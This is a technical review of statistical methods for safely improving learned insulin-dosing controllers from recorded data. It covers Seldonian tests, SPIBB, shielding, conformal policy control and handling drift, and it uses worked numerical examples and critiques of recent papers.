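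Adult#008, the patient in the tutorial, needed about 1,000 days for a solution every time, while adult#003 needed only 180. Several differences may explain this. The tutorial used half its records for the search and had no control variate. The fifth power in its harm score also lets a few very bad days dominate the average, which makes the average noisier. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most. Given the adult#008 result, six months may not be enough for a clinic without a good model of the patient.

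As in the adult#003 experiment, the reward and the harm limit favoured the same settings. The baseline's total penalty was 6.1, and 5.4 of that (89%) came from readings below 108. The constrained learner matched the unconstrained one on reward, which the Seldonian Toolkit developers attribute to how closely the two scores agree. They also say the approach works for the simulator's other patients, but the tutorial gives results for only one. Many of the others were unsuitable for any method of this kind.

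### How much a zero count shows

A set of trials can contain no harmful results by luck, just as a patient's records can contain no harmful days by luck. The Clopper-Pearson bound applies here too, and the table gives the highest failure rate compatible with a zero count at 95% confidence.

| Trials without a harmful result | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 200 (adult#003, main experiment) | 1.5% |
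| 100 (adult#008) | 3.0% |
| 32 (each additional experiment) | 8.9% |

The first two figures are below 5%, which supports the claim that the algorithm kept within its δ for these two patients. The experiments would not support a δ of 0.01, which would take 299 trials without a failure. The sets of 32 trials are too small to confirm even the 5% limit on their own. One failure in 32 would be 3.1% and two would be 6.3%, so "well below 5%" almost certainly means zero failures.

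The zero counts include trials that ended with No Solution Found. If the constrained learner returned a new range in only 20 of 200 trials with a month of data, and none was harmful, up to 14% of the ranges it returns at that stage could still be harmful. The main results do not establish how often returned ranges are harmful, which a patient who has just received new settings after one month would want to know.

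More trials would make these figures more precise but would not make the simulated patients more realistic. A virtual patient's metabolism does not change, and the meals follow the same random pattern all year. The code for adult#008 also resets the patient each morning, so a late dinner dose cannot affect the next day. In real patients, one day can affect the next, and they also fall ill, exercise and change their habits.

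Thomas and colleagues describe the experiment as an illustration and list what a clinical version would need. The calculator should account for insulin still active from earlier doses, which theirs omits, and for physical activity. The algorithm could also adjust the target glucose and the background insulin. Before any trial in people, they would want further simulations with the exact controller, harm measure and algorithm intended for patients. These simulations should include exercise and a realistic delay between an injection and its measured effect.

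### Learned insulin dosing outside the Seldonian framework

Automated insulin delivery is in everyday use, but current devices typically rely on conventional control methods. Some react to how far glucose is from its target and how fast it is changing, and others use a model to predict glucose and plan doses. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of people who use automated delivery still miss the recommended clinical targets, compared with nearly 80% of all people with type 1 diabetes. This is one reason researchers are trying reinforcement learning.

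Researchers have also tested run-to-run control, both in simulators and on patients. This method adjusts the insulin for each part of the day according to how the same part went the day before. A setting called the gain determines how strongly the controller reacts, and researchers usually estimate it for a whole population or tune it by hand. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a Seldonian algorithm could adjust the gain for an individual patient, changing it only when that patient's records support the change.

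Reinforcement learning has had at least one small trial in people. In *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Wang, Liu and colleagues reported using it to set insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average glucose fell and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. This first result is encouraging, but no cases among 16 patients is still compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. The trial is also weak evidence about mealtime dosing at home in type 1 diabetes, because its patients had a different disease and were supervised.

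More recent systems are designed to prevent low glucose one dose at a time. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) presents TSODE, a controller that learns which doses earn the best reward at each glucose level and trend. Before giving a dose, TSODE forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes and widens the forecast based on the size of its past errors, a technique called conformal calibration. If the forecast glucose is too low or falls too fast, TSODE looks for the largest smaller dose that passes the check, and gives no insulin if it finds none. Fixed rules also cap the insulin active in the body and limit doses late at night. TSODE skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising.

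The researchers simulated 44 days for each virtual patient, 30 for learning and 14 for evaluation, with the same meals at the same times every day. The table gives the averages for six patients.

| Controller | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed meal-dose rule | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Conventional feedback control | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Model-based control with learned dose choice | 75.9% | 23.1% |
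| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% |

The 87.9% time in range reported for TSODE in the abstract is the average for the three patients listed individually. The average for all six patients was 83.8%.

TSODE left glucose below 70 mg/dL for 8.8% of the time, or more than two hours a day. That is over twice the American Diabetes Association's 4% limit for most adults. Whether TSODE would pass a safety test depends on the baseline. It would easily pass against either of the other automated controllers, but it should fail against the fixed meal-dose rule, which caused no lows. That rule, however, left glucose above 180 mg/dL for about 85% of the time. No doctor would want to keep such a baseline, which is a reason to use a fixed limit on lows instead of one set by the baseline.

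TSODE's forecast check comes with a probability, but it covers only the 30 minutes after one dose. Mealtime insulin acts for hours, so many small doses can each pass the check and together cause low blood sugar later. The check also does not compare the controller's average harm with that of the treatment it replaces. The 8.8% result shows that a controller can check individual doses and still leave a patient's blood sugar low for much of the day.

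Khamesian and colleagues' GUIDE gives advice instead of controlling a pump. Once an hour it recommends doing nothing, eating 5 to 50 grams of carbohydrate or injecting 2 to 15 units of insulin. The researchers trained a glucose model for each of 25 people with type 1 diabetes, using that person's records, and compared several learning algorithms on these models. The best algorithm kept glucose in range 85.5% of the time on average, with little hypoglycaemia. It favours actions similar to the patient's own past behaviour, which makes extreme advice less likely.

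This evaluation uses data from real people, but none of them followed GUIDE's advice. It assumes that patients would do everything GUIDE recommends, and any error in a glucose model carries over to the results. Other learned controllers that Khamesian and colleagues review use similar safeguards. One suspends insulin during hypoglycaemia, and others use a reward that penalises glucose outside the normal range.

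| System | How it limits low glucose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seldonian algorithm (2017, 2019) | Approximate statistical test that average harm does not exceed the baseline's | Ten virtual adults |
| Seldonian Toolkit version | Statistical test against a limit set from 5,000 baseline days | One virtual adult |
| TSODE (2025) | Forecast check on each dose, with dose caps | Six virtual adults |
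| GUIDE (2026) | Preference for the patient's usual actions, with a limited dose range | Glucose models of 25 people |

Of the systems in the table, only the Seldonian ones limit the chance of adopting a controller that causes more harm than the baseline. They don't stop individual dangerous doses, which a forecast check might catch. A clinic could use both by building the forecast check into the candidate controller and using the safety test to decide whether to adopt that controller.

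Old records would not be enough to test TSODE in this way. It makes a decision every three minutes, and once its learning phase ends it always picks the dose with the best average reward. The weight for a day's record would therefore be a product of hundreds of ratios, and nearly always zero. Instead, the clinic would have to choose at random each morning whether the patient uses the old controller or TSODE that day, then compare the harm on the two sets of days. Because the patient would use TSODE before it had passed the test, a doctor would first have to judge it safe enough to try.

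## Methods that keep the old controller where data are thin

The safety test accepts or rejects a controller as a whole. If a candidate improves treatment in nine common situations but makes it worse in a rare tenth one, the test can only accept or reject all ten changes together. Another family of methods changes the controller only in situations where the records support a change and keeps the baseline everywhere else.

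### Baseline bootstrapping step by step

The best-known method of this kind is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019. It applies when observations and actions fall into a limited number of categories. A *state* is what the controller observes before a decision, and a *state-action pair* is one action in one state, such as a high dose on an evening after exercise. The algorithm has six steps:

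1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the records.
2. Build a model of the patient from the same counts. If glucose fell too low after 3 of 60 high doses in some state, the model gives that outcome a probability of 5%.
3. Mark every pair with a count below a threshold N as uncertain.
4. Give each uncertain pair the same probability as under the baseline.
5. In each state, add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions and give the whole sum to the one with the highest expected future reward in the model.
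6. Recompute the expected future rewards under the new controller, and repeat step 5 until nothing changes.

Suppose a patient has records of 200 rest evenings and 40 exercise evenings, with a reward between 0 and 100 for each evening and a threshold of 15.

| Evening | Dose | Baseline's probability | Times recorded | Average reward in records | SPIBB's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Low | 20% | 40 | 60 | 0% |
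| Rest | Standard | 60% | 120 | 70 | 0% |
| Rest | High | 20% | 40 | 74 | 100% |
| Exercise | Low | 45% | 18 | 72 | 95% |
| Exercise | Standard | 50% | 20 | 65 | 0% |
| Exercise | High | 5% | 2 | 90 | 5% |

A learner that picked the dose with the best recorded average would always give the high dose after exercise, because of two lucky evenings. Suppose that dose's true average reward is 30 and the other recorded averages are correct. The average reward is then 68.4 for the baseline, 66.7 for the simple learner and 73.3 for SPIBB. SPIBB avoids the mistake because it keeps the baseline's 5% probability of giving the high dose. For the same reason, it cannot correct the baseline's rare mistakes, and the patient still gets the dangerous dose on one exercise evening in twenty.

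### A guarantee with slack

SPIBB's guarantee has the form

Pr( V_new ≥ V_baseline − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where V is a controller's expected total reward, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ per decision. The slack ζ works like the margin in a safety test, but for total reward. Engelen and colleagues give a count that is high enough for any chosen ζ and δ:

N = 32 · V_max² / ( ζ² · (1 − γ)² ) · ln( 8 · S² · A² / δ )

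Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and V_max the largest possible total reward. (The printed formula has ζ instead of ζ², but the error shrinks with the square root of the count, so the square is necessary.)

With two states, three actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9, V_max is 10. For a tolerated loss of 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 2.8 million records of each state-action pair. At one dose an evening, collecting that many records of a single pair would take more than 7,500 years. The number is so high because the proof allows for the worst possible model errors for every pair at once, and because those errors build up over future decisions. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the count by 100 if the tolerated loss stays the same fraction of V_max.

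In practice, researchers choose N and δ and then calculate ζ. With N = 100 in this example, the tightest bound that Engelen and colleagues cite gives a ζ of about 124, minus the improvement the model predicts. Total rewards lie between −10 and 10, so no controller could do more than 20 worse than the old one, and the guarantee would hold for any controller. At realistic counts, SPIBB is therefore a sensible rule of thumb, but its δ is not useful. A user who wants a useful δ can treat the controller SPIBB produces as a candidate and run the safety test on data reserved for that test.

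The pooling method of Engelen and colleagues helps here because it combines the counts of state-action pairs, though only if all their outcome probabilities match. In the example, suppose the user knows that the patient responds to a high dose after exercise the same way at lunch as in the evening, and the records contain 14 such lunches. The pooled count is then 16, which is above the threshold.

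Their method for ruling out inferior actions needs no records. It calculates the best and worst total reward that could follow each action under any values of the unknown probabilities. The simplest version removes an action if its best case is worse than another action's worst case. A version that needs more computation works directly with the formulas for the probabilities and can rule out more actions.

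### Protecting a named harm as well as the reward

SPIBB protects the overall reward, but a particular harm can still become more common. In the example, suppose hypoglycaemia follows 1% of low, 3% of standard and 8% of high doses on rest evenings, and 4%, 8% and 40% on exercise evenings. Hypoglycaemia then occurs on 4.3% of evenings under the baseline and 7.6% under SPIBB's controller, although the average reward rises by nearly 5 points. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) makes the same objection in general terms, that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and does not guarantee that the new controller is safe.

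Satija and colleagues extended SPIBB to multiple objectives in 2021. The user supplies several scores, such as a reward and a harm, and says how to trade them off. The new controller must, with high probability, do at least as well as the baseline on each score separately.

One way to meet such a requirement is to forbid any increase in harm within each state. On rest evenings, the best mixture of doses that keeps hypoglycaemia at or below the baseline's 3.6% rate is 88% standard and 12% high. After exercise, SPIBB's choice already reduces the rate from 7.8% to 5.8%. Overall, the reward rises from 68.4 to 70.4 and hypoglycaemia falls to 4.0%. The harm constraint removes more than half of the gain in reward. These figures treat the hypoglycaemia rates as known. Like rewards, these rates are hard to estimate well in every state, because the records rarely contain enough events.

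Galesloot and colleagues instead combine SPIBB with a *shield*, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the learner chooses among the rest. The user lists the states to avoid and the states to reach, and must know which transitions between states are possible. For each transition, the method computes an interval around the estimated probability, with a half-width of

√( ln(2 / δ_T) / (2N) )

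where N is the number of times the state-action pair occurs and δ_T is the total δ divided by the number of transitions. It then calculates each action's chance of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one, using the worst probabilities within the intervals. The shield blocks actions for which this chance is too low.

With 12 possible transitions and δ = 0.05, an action that led to hypoglycaemia in 4 of 100 records could have a true rate of nearly 22%. Bringing that upper limit below 10% would take about 860 records at the same observed rate. Galesloot and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality for simplicity and note that tighter intervals are possible. A shield still needs far fewer records than SPIBB's formula requires, because it uses the intervals to calculate the risk directly.

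To keep the calculation manageable, however, the shield counts only the risk from the current state onward and ignores risks already taken. If it allows a 5% risk, a controller could take that risk at each of three meals, as long as a safe continuation was available each time. The total risk for the day would be about 14%. In experiments on four benchmarks, shielding prevented unsafe controllers in most cases. It also improved average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

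### When states are too many to count

Counting works for a table of states but not for camera images or a continuous glucose trace, where the same state almost never occurs twice. For such data, learning algorithms often use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will follow each action. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) explain why such a model fails where data are thin. Training minimises the average error over the recorded experience, so errors in a region that the old controller almost never visited hardly affect the average. In their illustration, the model assigns a reward of 20 to a region where every true reward is negative, and the best plan in the model goes straight to that region.

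A network can also treat two different situations as the same. Suppose an action earns 2 points in one situation and loses 20 in a similar one that occurs 10% of the time. If the old controller rarely tried that action, the records contain too little data for the network to learn to distinguish the situations. A controller that starts choosing the action in both would average 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 points.

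Delgrange and colleagues limit how much each update can change the controller. The new probability of an action, divided by the old one, must lie between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, a probability of 0.5 can change only to a value between 0.4 and 0.6. They prove that such updates steadily improve the expected reward if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the updates use the true advantage of each action. They also derive guarantees for updates that use a sufficiently accurate world model. Their algorithm matched or exceeded PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a set of Atari games.

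This work extends safe improvement to much larger problems, but the learner collects new data as it learns instead of using fixed records. It also guards against a drop in total reward rather than a named harm. Its most useful lesson for insulin is that a model's average accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy in the situations a new controller would create.

### Abstaining, then testing

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, combine local caution with a test of the whole controller. They consider a single choice between treating and not treating each person. Their algorithm uses half of the training data to find the rule with the best estimated outcome, along with other rules that do nearly as well. Where one of these rules disagrees with the best one, a modified rule can abstain. The algorithm then uses the other half of the data to choose among the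 modified rules, with a small bonus for abstaining.

The baseline then decides wherever the chosen rule abstains. The algorithm repeats this for several bonus sizes and tests the resulting controllers in order on held-out data, dividing δ equally among the tests. It returns the first controller whose lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero.

This method falls back on the baseline where the data support several good rules that disagree, instead of counting records as SPIBB does. Such disagreement can occur even in common situations if the treatment makes little difference there. Falling back also makes the test easier to pass, because the estimated outcomes of the new rule and the baseline cancel exactly where the two agree. If they agree for 70% of people, and people's outcomes are about equally variable, the standard error of the difference falls by about 45%.

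Sawarni and colleagues compared their abstaining method with two versions of high-confidence policy improvement, one using a t-test and one using a finite-sample bound, and with a learner that picks the rule with the best estimated outcome and tests it once. The data were synthetic, with 200 to 5,000 people per data set and δ = 0.05. Across more than 2,000 runs, the abstaining method returned a rule worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 500 people or fewer, the learner that tests a single rule did best. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method improved on the baseline most often and by the largest amount.

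The pattern is plausible, because abstention requires splitting the data further and testing several controllers, which is harder to do well with small samples. The evidence comes from one kind of artificial problem, in which the effect of treatment depends on two of five characteristics in a simple way. The paper also gives the number of runs per setting as 100 in one place and 500 in another. With 100 runs, an error rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

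### Capping the change from the old controller

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses data to set how far a new controller may move from the old one. The method starts with a safe controller, whose average harm is already within the limit, and an untested optimised controller. For each action, it takes the smaller of the optimised controller's probability and the safe controller's probability multiplied by a cap, β. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

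Suppose the safe controller gives low, standard and high doses with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the optimised controller gives them with probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80%. Hypoglycaemia follows 1% of low doses, 3% of standard doses and 10% of high doses.

| Cap (β) | Low dose | Standard dose | High dose | True rate of hypoglycaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 2.7% |
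| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 8.5% |

The lowest cap reproduces the safe controller, and the highest reproduces the optimised one. Because of the rescaling, the final ratio can exceed the cap. With a cap of 2, the high dose becomes five times as likely as under the safe controller.

The algorithm chooses the cap by starting from the lowest value and working upward. At each value, it uses importance weights to estimate the capped controller's harm from the safe controller's records. It makes the estimate cautious by adding one imaginary record with the maximum harm and the largest weight. It stops at the first value where the estimate exceeds the harm limit and keeps the value before it. Testing every value and picking the highest one that seemed to satisfy the limit would favour values that looked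 safe by luck.

Suppose the limit is 5% and the safe controller has 1,000 recorded days that match the rates above exactly. The estimate reaches 5% at a cap of about 0.84. The resulting controller gives the high dose 30% of the time and has a true rate of 4.7%.

To use the capped controller, the software draws an action from the optimised controller. It divides the safe controller's probability of that action by the optimised controller's and multiplies the result by β. It accepts the action with that probability, or always if the result is above 1, and draws again if it rejects the action. With a cap of 1, it always accepts low and standard doses and accepts a high dose one time in eight, so it needs about 3.3 draws on average. This *rejection sampling* avoids the rescaling step. Rescaling would be impossible for a language model because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible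 text.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of problem. In the first, an algorithm chose which data to learn from and had to keep the share of unsuitable choices at or below 20%. It stayed within that limit on all three data sets while its prediction error fell. In the second, a small language model designed artificial sequences that imitate biological molecules. Without a limit, the share of unusable sequences soon rose above 80%. Limits somewhat above 60% slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These experiments show that the method can control a failure rate, but the failures only wasted evaluations, and limits of 20% or 60% would be too high for a dangerous medical harm.

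### Expected harm and high probability

The guarantee for conformal policy control concerns expected harm:

E[harm] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

Here α is the harm limit, B is the largest possible harm, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one record is replaced by another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, expected harm is at most 6.9%. The proof also requires exact weights, which take too long to calculate in practice, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

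The expectation averages over the random records as well as future use, so good runs of the procedure can compensate for bad ones. Suppose a procedure returns a controller with a 2% rate of hypoglycaemia in 80% of runs and one with a 17% rate in the other 20%. Its expected rate is 5%, so it satisfies a 5% limit on expected harm. But one run in five returns a controller with more than three times the permitted rate, which a high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 would not allow.

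A high-probability guarantee has the opposite weakness, because it does not limit how bad the rare failures are. A procedure that gives a 5% harm rate in 95% of runs and a 60% harm rate in the rest satisfies δ = 0.05, although its expected harm rate is 7.75%. In general, a 5% limit with δ = 0.05 ensures only that the expected harm rate is at most 9.75%.

An expected-harm guarantee usually needs less data than a high-probability one. Suppose 100 recorded days have equal weight and the limit is 5%. If four days are harmful, adding the imaginary harmful day gives an estimate of 5 / 101, just under 5%, so the controller passes the expected-harm check. It fails the high-probability test, which allows at most one harmful day, because the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for four harmful days in 100 is 8.9%. A controller with a true harm rate of 8% would pass the expected-harm check in about 9% of data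 sets and the high-probability test in about 0.2%.

The choice between a limit on expected harm and a high-probability guarantee depends on who bears the risk. A clinic that runs the procedure separately for thousands of patients may care most about the total number of hypoglycaemic days, which expected harm describes well. A patient who uses one controller for months has no other runs to offset a bad one, so the high-probability guarantee is more relevant.

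### Limiting harm to individuals

A limit on average harm can leave some people worse off. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) therefore limits the probability that a new person receives a treatment and ends up worse off than they would have been without it.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so the method uses cautious substitutes. In its simplest version, any treated person with a bad outcome counts as possibly harmed, even if the outcome would have been bad anyway. A model predicts how likely each person is to do well with treatment. For a new person, the method computes

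p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

where n is the number of treated people in the calibration data and k is the number of them who had a bad outcome despite a prediction at least as good as the new person's. The new person receives the treatment only if p ≤ α. With 199 treated people, k = 7 and α = 5%, p is 4% and the person receives it. With k = 12, p is 6.5% and the person does not.

The full method also uses untreated people, since the treatment might have harmed those who did well without it. If 70% of people like the new person do well with treatment and 10% do well without it, the treatment can harm at most 10% of them, because it can harm only those who would have done well without it. Here, untreated people give a tighter limit than treated people. The guarantee holds for any sample size in a randomised experiment, even if the prediction model is poor. In observational data, the guarantee holds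 only approximately, in large samples, and requires a good model of either the outcomes or who received treatment.

This guarantee is also an average over data sets and new people. At α = 5%, the expected number of people harmed is at most 50 per 1,000, where the 1,000 includes people who do not receive the treatment. If only 100 of them receive it, 50 of those 100 could be harmed. Jin and Egami note that giving the treatment to a random 5% of people would also satisfy the guarantee, so meeting the limit does not by itself make a treatment rule good. The method covers one yes/no treatment with a yes/no outcome, so it could help decide who should switch to an automated pump but could not set doses.

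### Certifying the records instead of the controller

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, apply a statistical test at an earlier stage, to the training data. They select recorded episodes that look safe and train a new controller to imitate them. The test guarantees a limit on the chance of certifying a selection with too large a share of unsafe episodes.

A model learns from comparisons of short clips, each labelled only with which clip is safer, and then scores whole episodes. The researchers draw 200 episodes at random and label each as within or over a *cost budget*, a limit on the total harm in one episode. The procedure tests the top 15% by score, then larger and larger selections, and certifies the last one before the first failure. In the experiments, the permitted share of unsafe episodes was 25% and δ was 0.1. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in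 the top 15%, and the first test passes only if at most 4 of these are unsafe. If it fails, the procedure returns a cautious selection without a certificate.

The resulting controllers stayed within the average cost budget on twelve of fifteen simulated robot tasks. Only four of the fifteen selections received a certificate, so most of the successes came without one. One reason for the small number of certificates is that the test counts an episode with a cost of 26 as unsafe when the budget is 25, although such an episode hardly affects the average.

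A controller can be unsafe even when few of the selected episodes are. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well below the permitted 25%, but the controller's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. That selection had no certificate. Even a comparison method that imitated only safe episodes exceeded the budget on three of twenty tasks.

This gap would be wider for insulin dosing, because a day can be safe by luck. Suppose one pair of settings leads to hypoglycaemia on 5% of days and another on 20%, and the baseline uses them equally often. The worse settings would still account for 46% of the days without hypoglycaemia. A controller that imitated only the days without hypoglycaemia would cause it on 11.9% of days, compared with 12.5% under the baseline.

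Certificates can also be misleading when they are rare. In repeated draws for a task with a simulated ant robot, the procedure issued a certificate less than 1% of the time, and all of those certificates were wrong. This still satisfies δ = 0.1, because δ limits wrong certificates as a share of all draws. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated chance of certification along with the certificate. They also tested the finished controllers by running them. This gives direct evidence of safety, but if the controller doses insulin, the test exposes someone to the risk.

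The table compares the methods, with the split-and-test procedure in the first row.

| Method | What it protects | What it assumes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split and test | Average of a named harm, with high probability | Future episodes resemble recorded ones | Known action probabilities and separate test data |
| SPIBB | Total reward, up to a slack, with high probability | The state contains everything relevant, and the baseline is acceptable | Countable states and a very high count for a useful guarantee |
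| Multi-objective SPIBB | Each named score relative to the baseline, with high probability | As for SPIBB | A separate score for each harm |
| Shielded SPIBB | Risk of reaching unsafe states from each state onward, with high probability | Known unsafe states and possible transitions | Hundreds of records per action for tight limits |
| Deep SPI | Total reward during learning | Small updates and an accurate world model | New data after each update |
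| Abstention with fallback | Average outcome relative to the baseline, with high probability | One yes/no decision per person | About 1,000 people or more to outperform simpler methods |
| Conformal policy control | Expected harm, up to a stability term | A safe old controller and stable conditions | Action probabilities under both controllers |
| Conformal policy learning | Probability that a person is treated and harmed | One yes/no treatment and outcome | A randomised experiment for the exact guarantee |
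| Certified safety curation | Share of unsafe episodes in the training data, with high probability | Random choice of the labelled episodes | Comparisons of clips and 200 labels |

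## Checking the assumptions and repeating the test after deployment

The safety test assumes that future days will resemble the recorded ones and that the records are accurate, and δ does not cover the chance that either assumption is false. The main threats are changes in the patient or the equipment, use on other patients, careless data preparation and false records, besides missing action probabilities, unrecorded causes and misuse of the test data. Each new update and each month of use adds risks that a single test does not control.

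### When the patient or the equipment changes

Suppose a candidate's rate of hypoglycaemia rises steadily from 4% of days to 12% over the recording period because the patient is becoming more sensitive to insulin. The average rate is 8%, so with a fixed limit of 10% and enough days, the candidate will pass even though its rate is above the limit by the end of the record. A longer record with the same rise from 4% to 12% makes the pass more certain.

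A limit set by the baseline's average gives some protection against changes over time. If the software draws the settings at random each morning, both controllers face the same changes, and an increase that affects both equally cancels out in the comparison. The test can still mislead if the difference between the controllers changes. For example, a candidate that gives more insulin may be safe during puberty, when insulin needs rise, but cause low blood sugar a few years later.

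| Change | What breaks | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth or insulin sensitivity | The recorded average no longer describes the patient | Harm rises or falls from month to month | Forecast the trend, or retest on recent days |
| Season | The records cover only part of the year | Harm differs between seasons | Record a full year, or limit approval to the season tested |
| Illness | The records contain too few sick days to test | Harm clusters in a few days | Use a doctor's plan on sick days instead of the new controller |
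| New sensor | The harm measure itself changes | Readings jump on the day of the change | Wear both sensors for some weeks, then correct the readings or start a new record |

A change of sensor is easy to overlook because the patient has not changed. If the new sensor reads 5 mg/dL higher than the old one, a true low that the old sensor showed as 52 now shows as 57, and the count of readings below 54 falls without any change in treatment.

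The simplest check for gradual change is to compare the candidate's harm rate in the first and second halves of the record, but it often misses a change. If the rate doubles from 5% to 10% halfway through a record with 340 relevant days, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the increase only about 55% of the time. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that conditions are stable.

### Forecasting the harm instead of averaging it

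Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, adapted the Seldonian design to gradual change. Their guarantee concerns performance in a chosen future episode instead of the average over past ones. The method, called SPIN, works as follows:

1. Use importance weights to estimate how the candidate would have performed on each recorded day.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates over time and extend it to the future day.
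3. Randomly flip the signs of the daily deviations from the curve, fit the curve again, and repeat this many times to see how much the forecast varies. This technique is called the *wild bootstrap*.
4. Do the same for the baseline.
5. Accept the candidate only if the lower bound on its future performance is above the upper bound for the baseline, with each bound at δ/2.

Replacing the curve with a horizontal line gives the ordinary test. Fitting the curve requires more data because a forecast is less certain than an average. If the trend is a straight line and the scatter around it is the same every day, the standard error at the end of the record is about twice that of the average, so the same precision takes four times as many days. For a forecast half a record's length into the future, the standard error is about 3.6 times that of the average.

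Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system, in which a user's interests changed with the seasons, and on a simulated patient whose insulin sensitivity changed over time. The target error rate was 5%. The table shows how often each method broke the guarantee in the recommender system.

| Speed of change | Forecasts without a safety test | Ordinary safety test | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
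| None | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slow | 37.6% | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 40.2% | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Fast | 38.6% | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The ordinary test did worst when change was slow, because the bounds then stay narrow enough for the test to pass candidates whose advantage is disappearing. Faster change makes the estimates noisier and the bounds wider, so the test keeps the old controller more often. Gradual drift is therefore not safe to ignore. In the diabetes simulation, both methods improved performance by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its error rate near 5%.

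SPIN's bounds are approximate, and its experiments protected total reward rather than a named harm. SPIN assumes a smooth curve, so its guarantee does not hold if the curve jumps, for example after a sensor upgrade. It also assumes that the treatment does not cause the change. Insulin dosing may violate this assumption because repeated episodes of low blood sugar can dull the symptoms that warn a patient of the next one.

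*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses changing conditions by starting with a safe controller and calculating a region of settings around it in which every controller still avoids actions labelled as unsafe. Later learning must stay inside that region. The safety guarantee covers only the original conditions, so it would be more useful for a patient whose winter routine returns each year than for one whose body has changed permanently. The method also labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state, so it would label many ordinary insulin doses unsafe. The experiments used two small grid worlds.

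### Patients whom the test did not cover

A controller that passes on one patient's records has no guarantee for another patient. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how much safety can deteriorate between patients. They built a simulator for people with type 1 diabetes, people with type 2 who use a pump, and people with type 2 who do not, with children, adolescents and adults in each group. The controllers recommended insulin and meals, and the simulated patients did not always follow the recommendations.

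The researchers trained controllers with eight learning algorithms designed to keep a safety cost below a limit. For each combination of diabetes type and age group, they trained on one virtual patient and evaluated on nine others. They aimed for more than 80% of time with glucose at 70–180 mg/dL and a score below 5 on a *risk index*, which gives extra weight to low glucose.

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none did on the new patients. For those seven, time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%, and the risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time for everyone.

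Training on a single patient probably makes this gap larger than training on many would. But a Seldonian algorithm for personal insulin settings also learns from one patient. The seven controllers could have correctly passed a safety test on their training patients and still failed on the next patient.

Kwon and colleagues also added a runtime shield to the trained controllers. A model adapted to each patient forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead, and the shield makes a recommendation less likely if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate. In type 2 patients with pumps, the shield raised time in range by about 14 points for the two algorithms that benefited most. In type 1 patients, it raised time in range by an average of about 4.5 points across all eight algorithms, though two got slightly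 worse.

The shield has a probability guarantee for each action it permits if the forecast errors stay within a known margin. The implementation makes a risky action less likely but still possible, and the shield does not check forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Unannounced meals and acute stress can also make the forecasts wrong. The shield is a useful second safeguard, but it does not replace a test on the new patient.

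A clinic can use a controller that worked for similar patients as the single candidate in that test. The new patient should stay on their own baseline until the candidate passes. Before relying on a pooled test, a reviewer should compare the new patient's age, type of diabetes and baseline rate of harm with those of the tested group. If they differ greatly, the group's average is weak evidence about this patient.

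### Records forced onto a fixed schedule

Clinical measurements and decisions happen at irregular times, but most learning algorithms are designed for data at regular intervals. Researchers therefore often divide each record into equal intervals and average the values in each, a step called *binning*. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning from healthcare records and found that 43 used data resampled in time.

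Averaging glucose over an interval can hide the harm. If glucose is 50 mg/dL for 15 minutes of a two-hour interval and 110 for the other 105, the average is 102.5, so a harm measure computed from the averages would miss a level 2 low.

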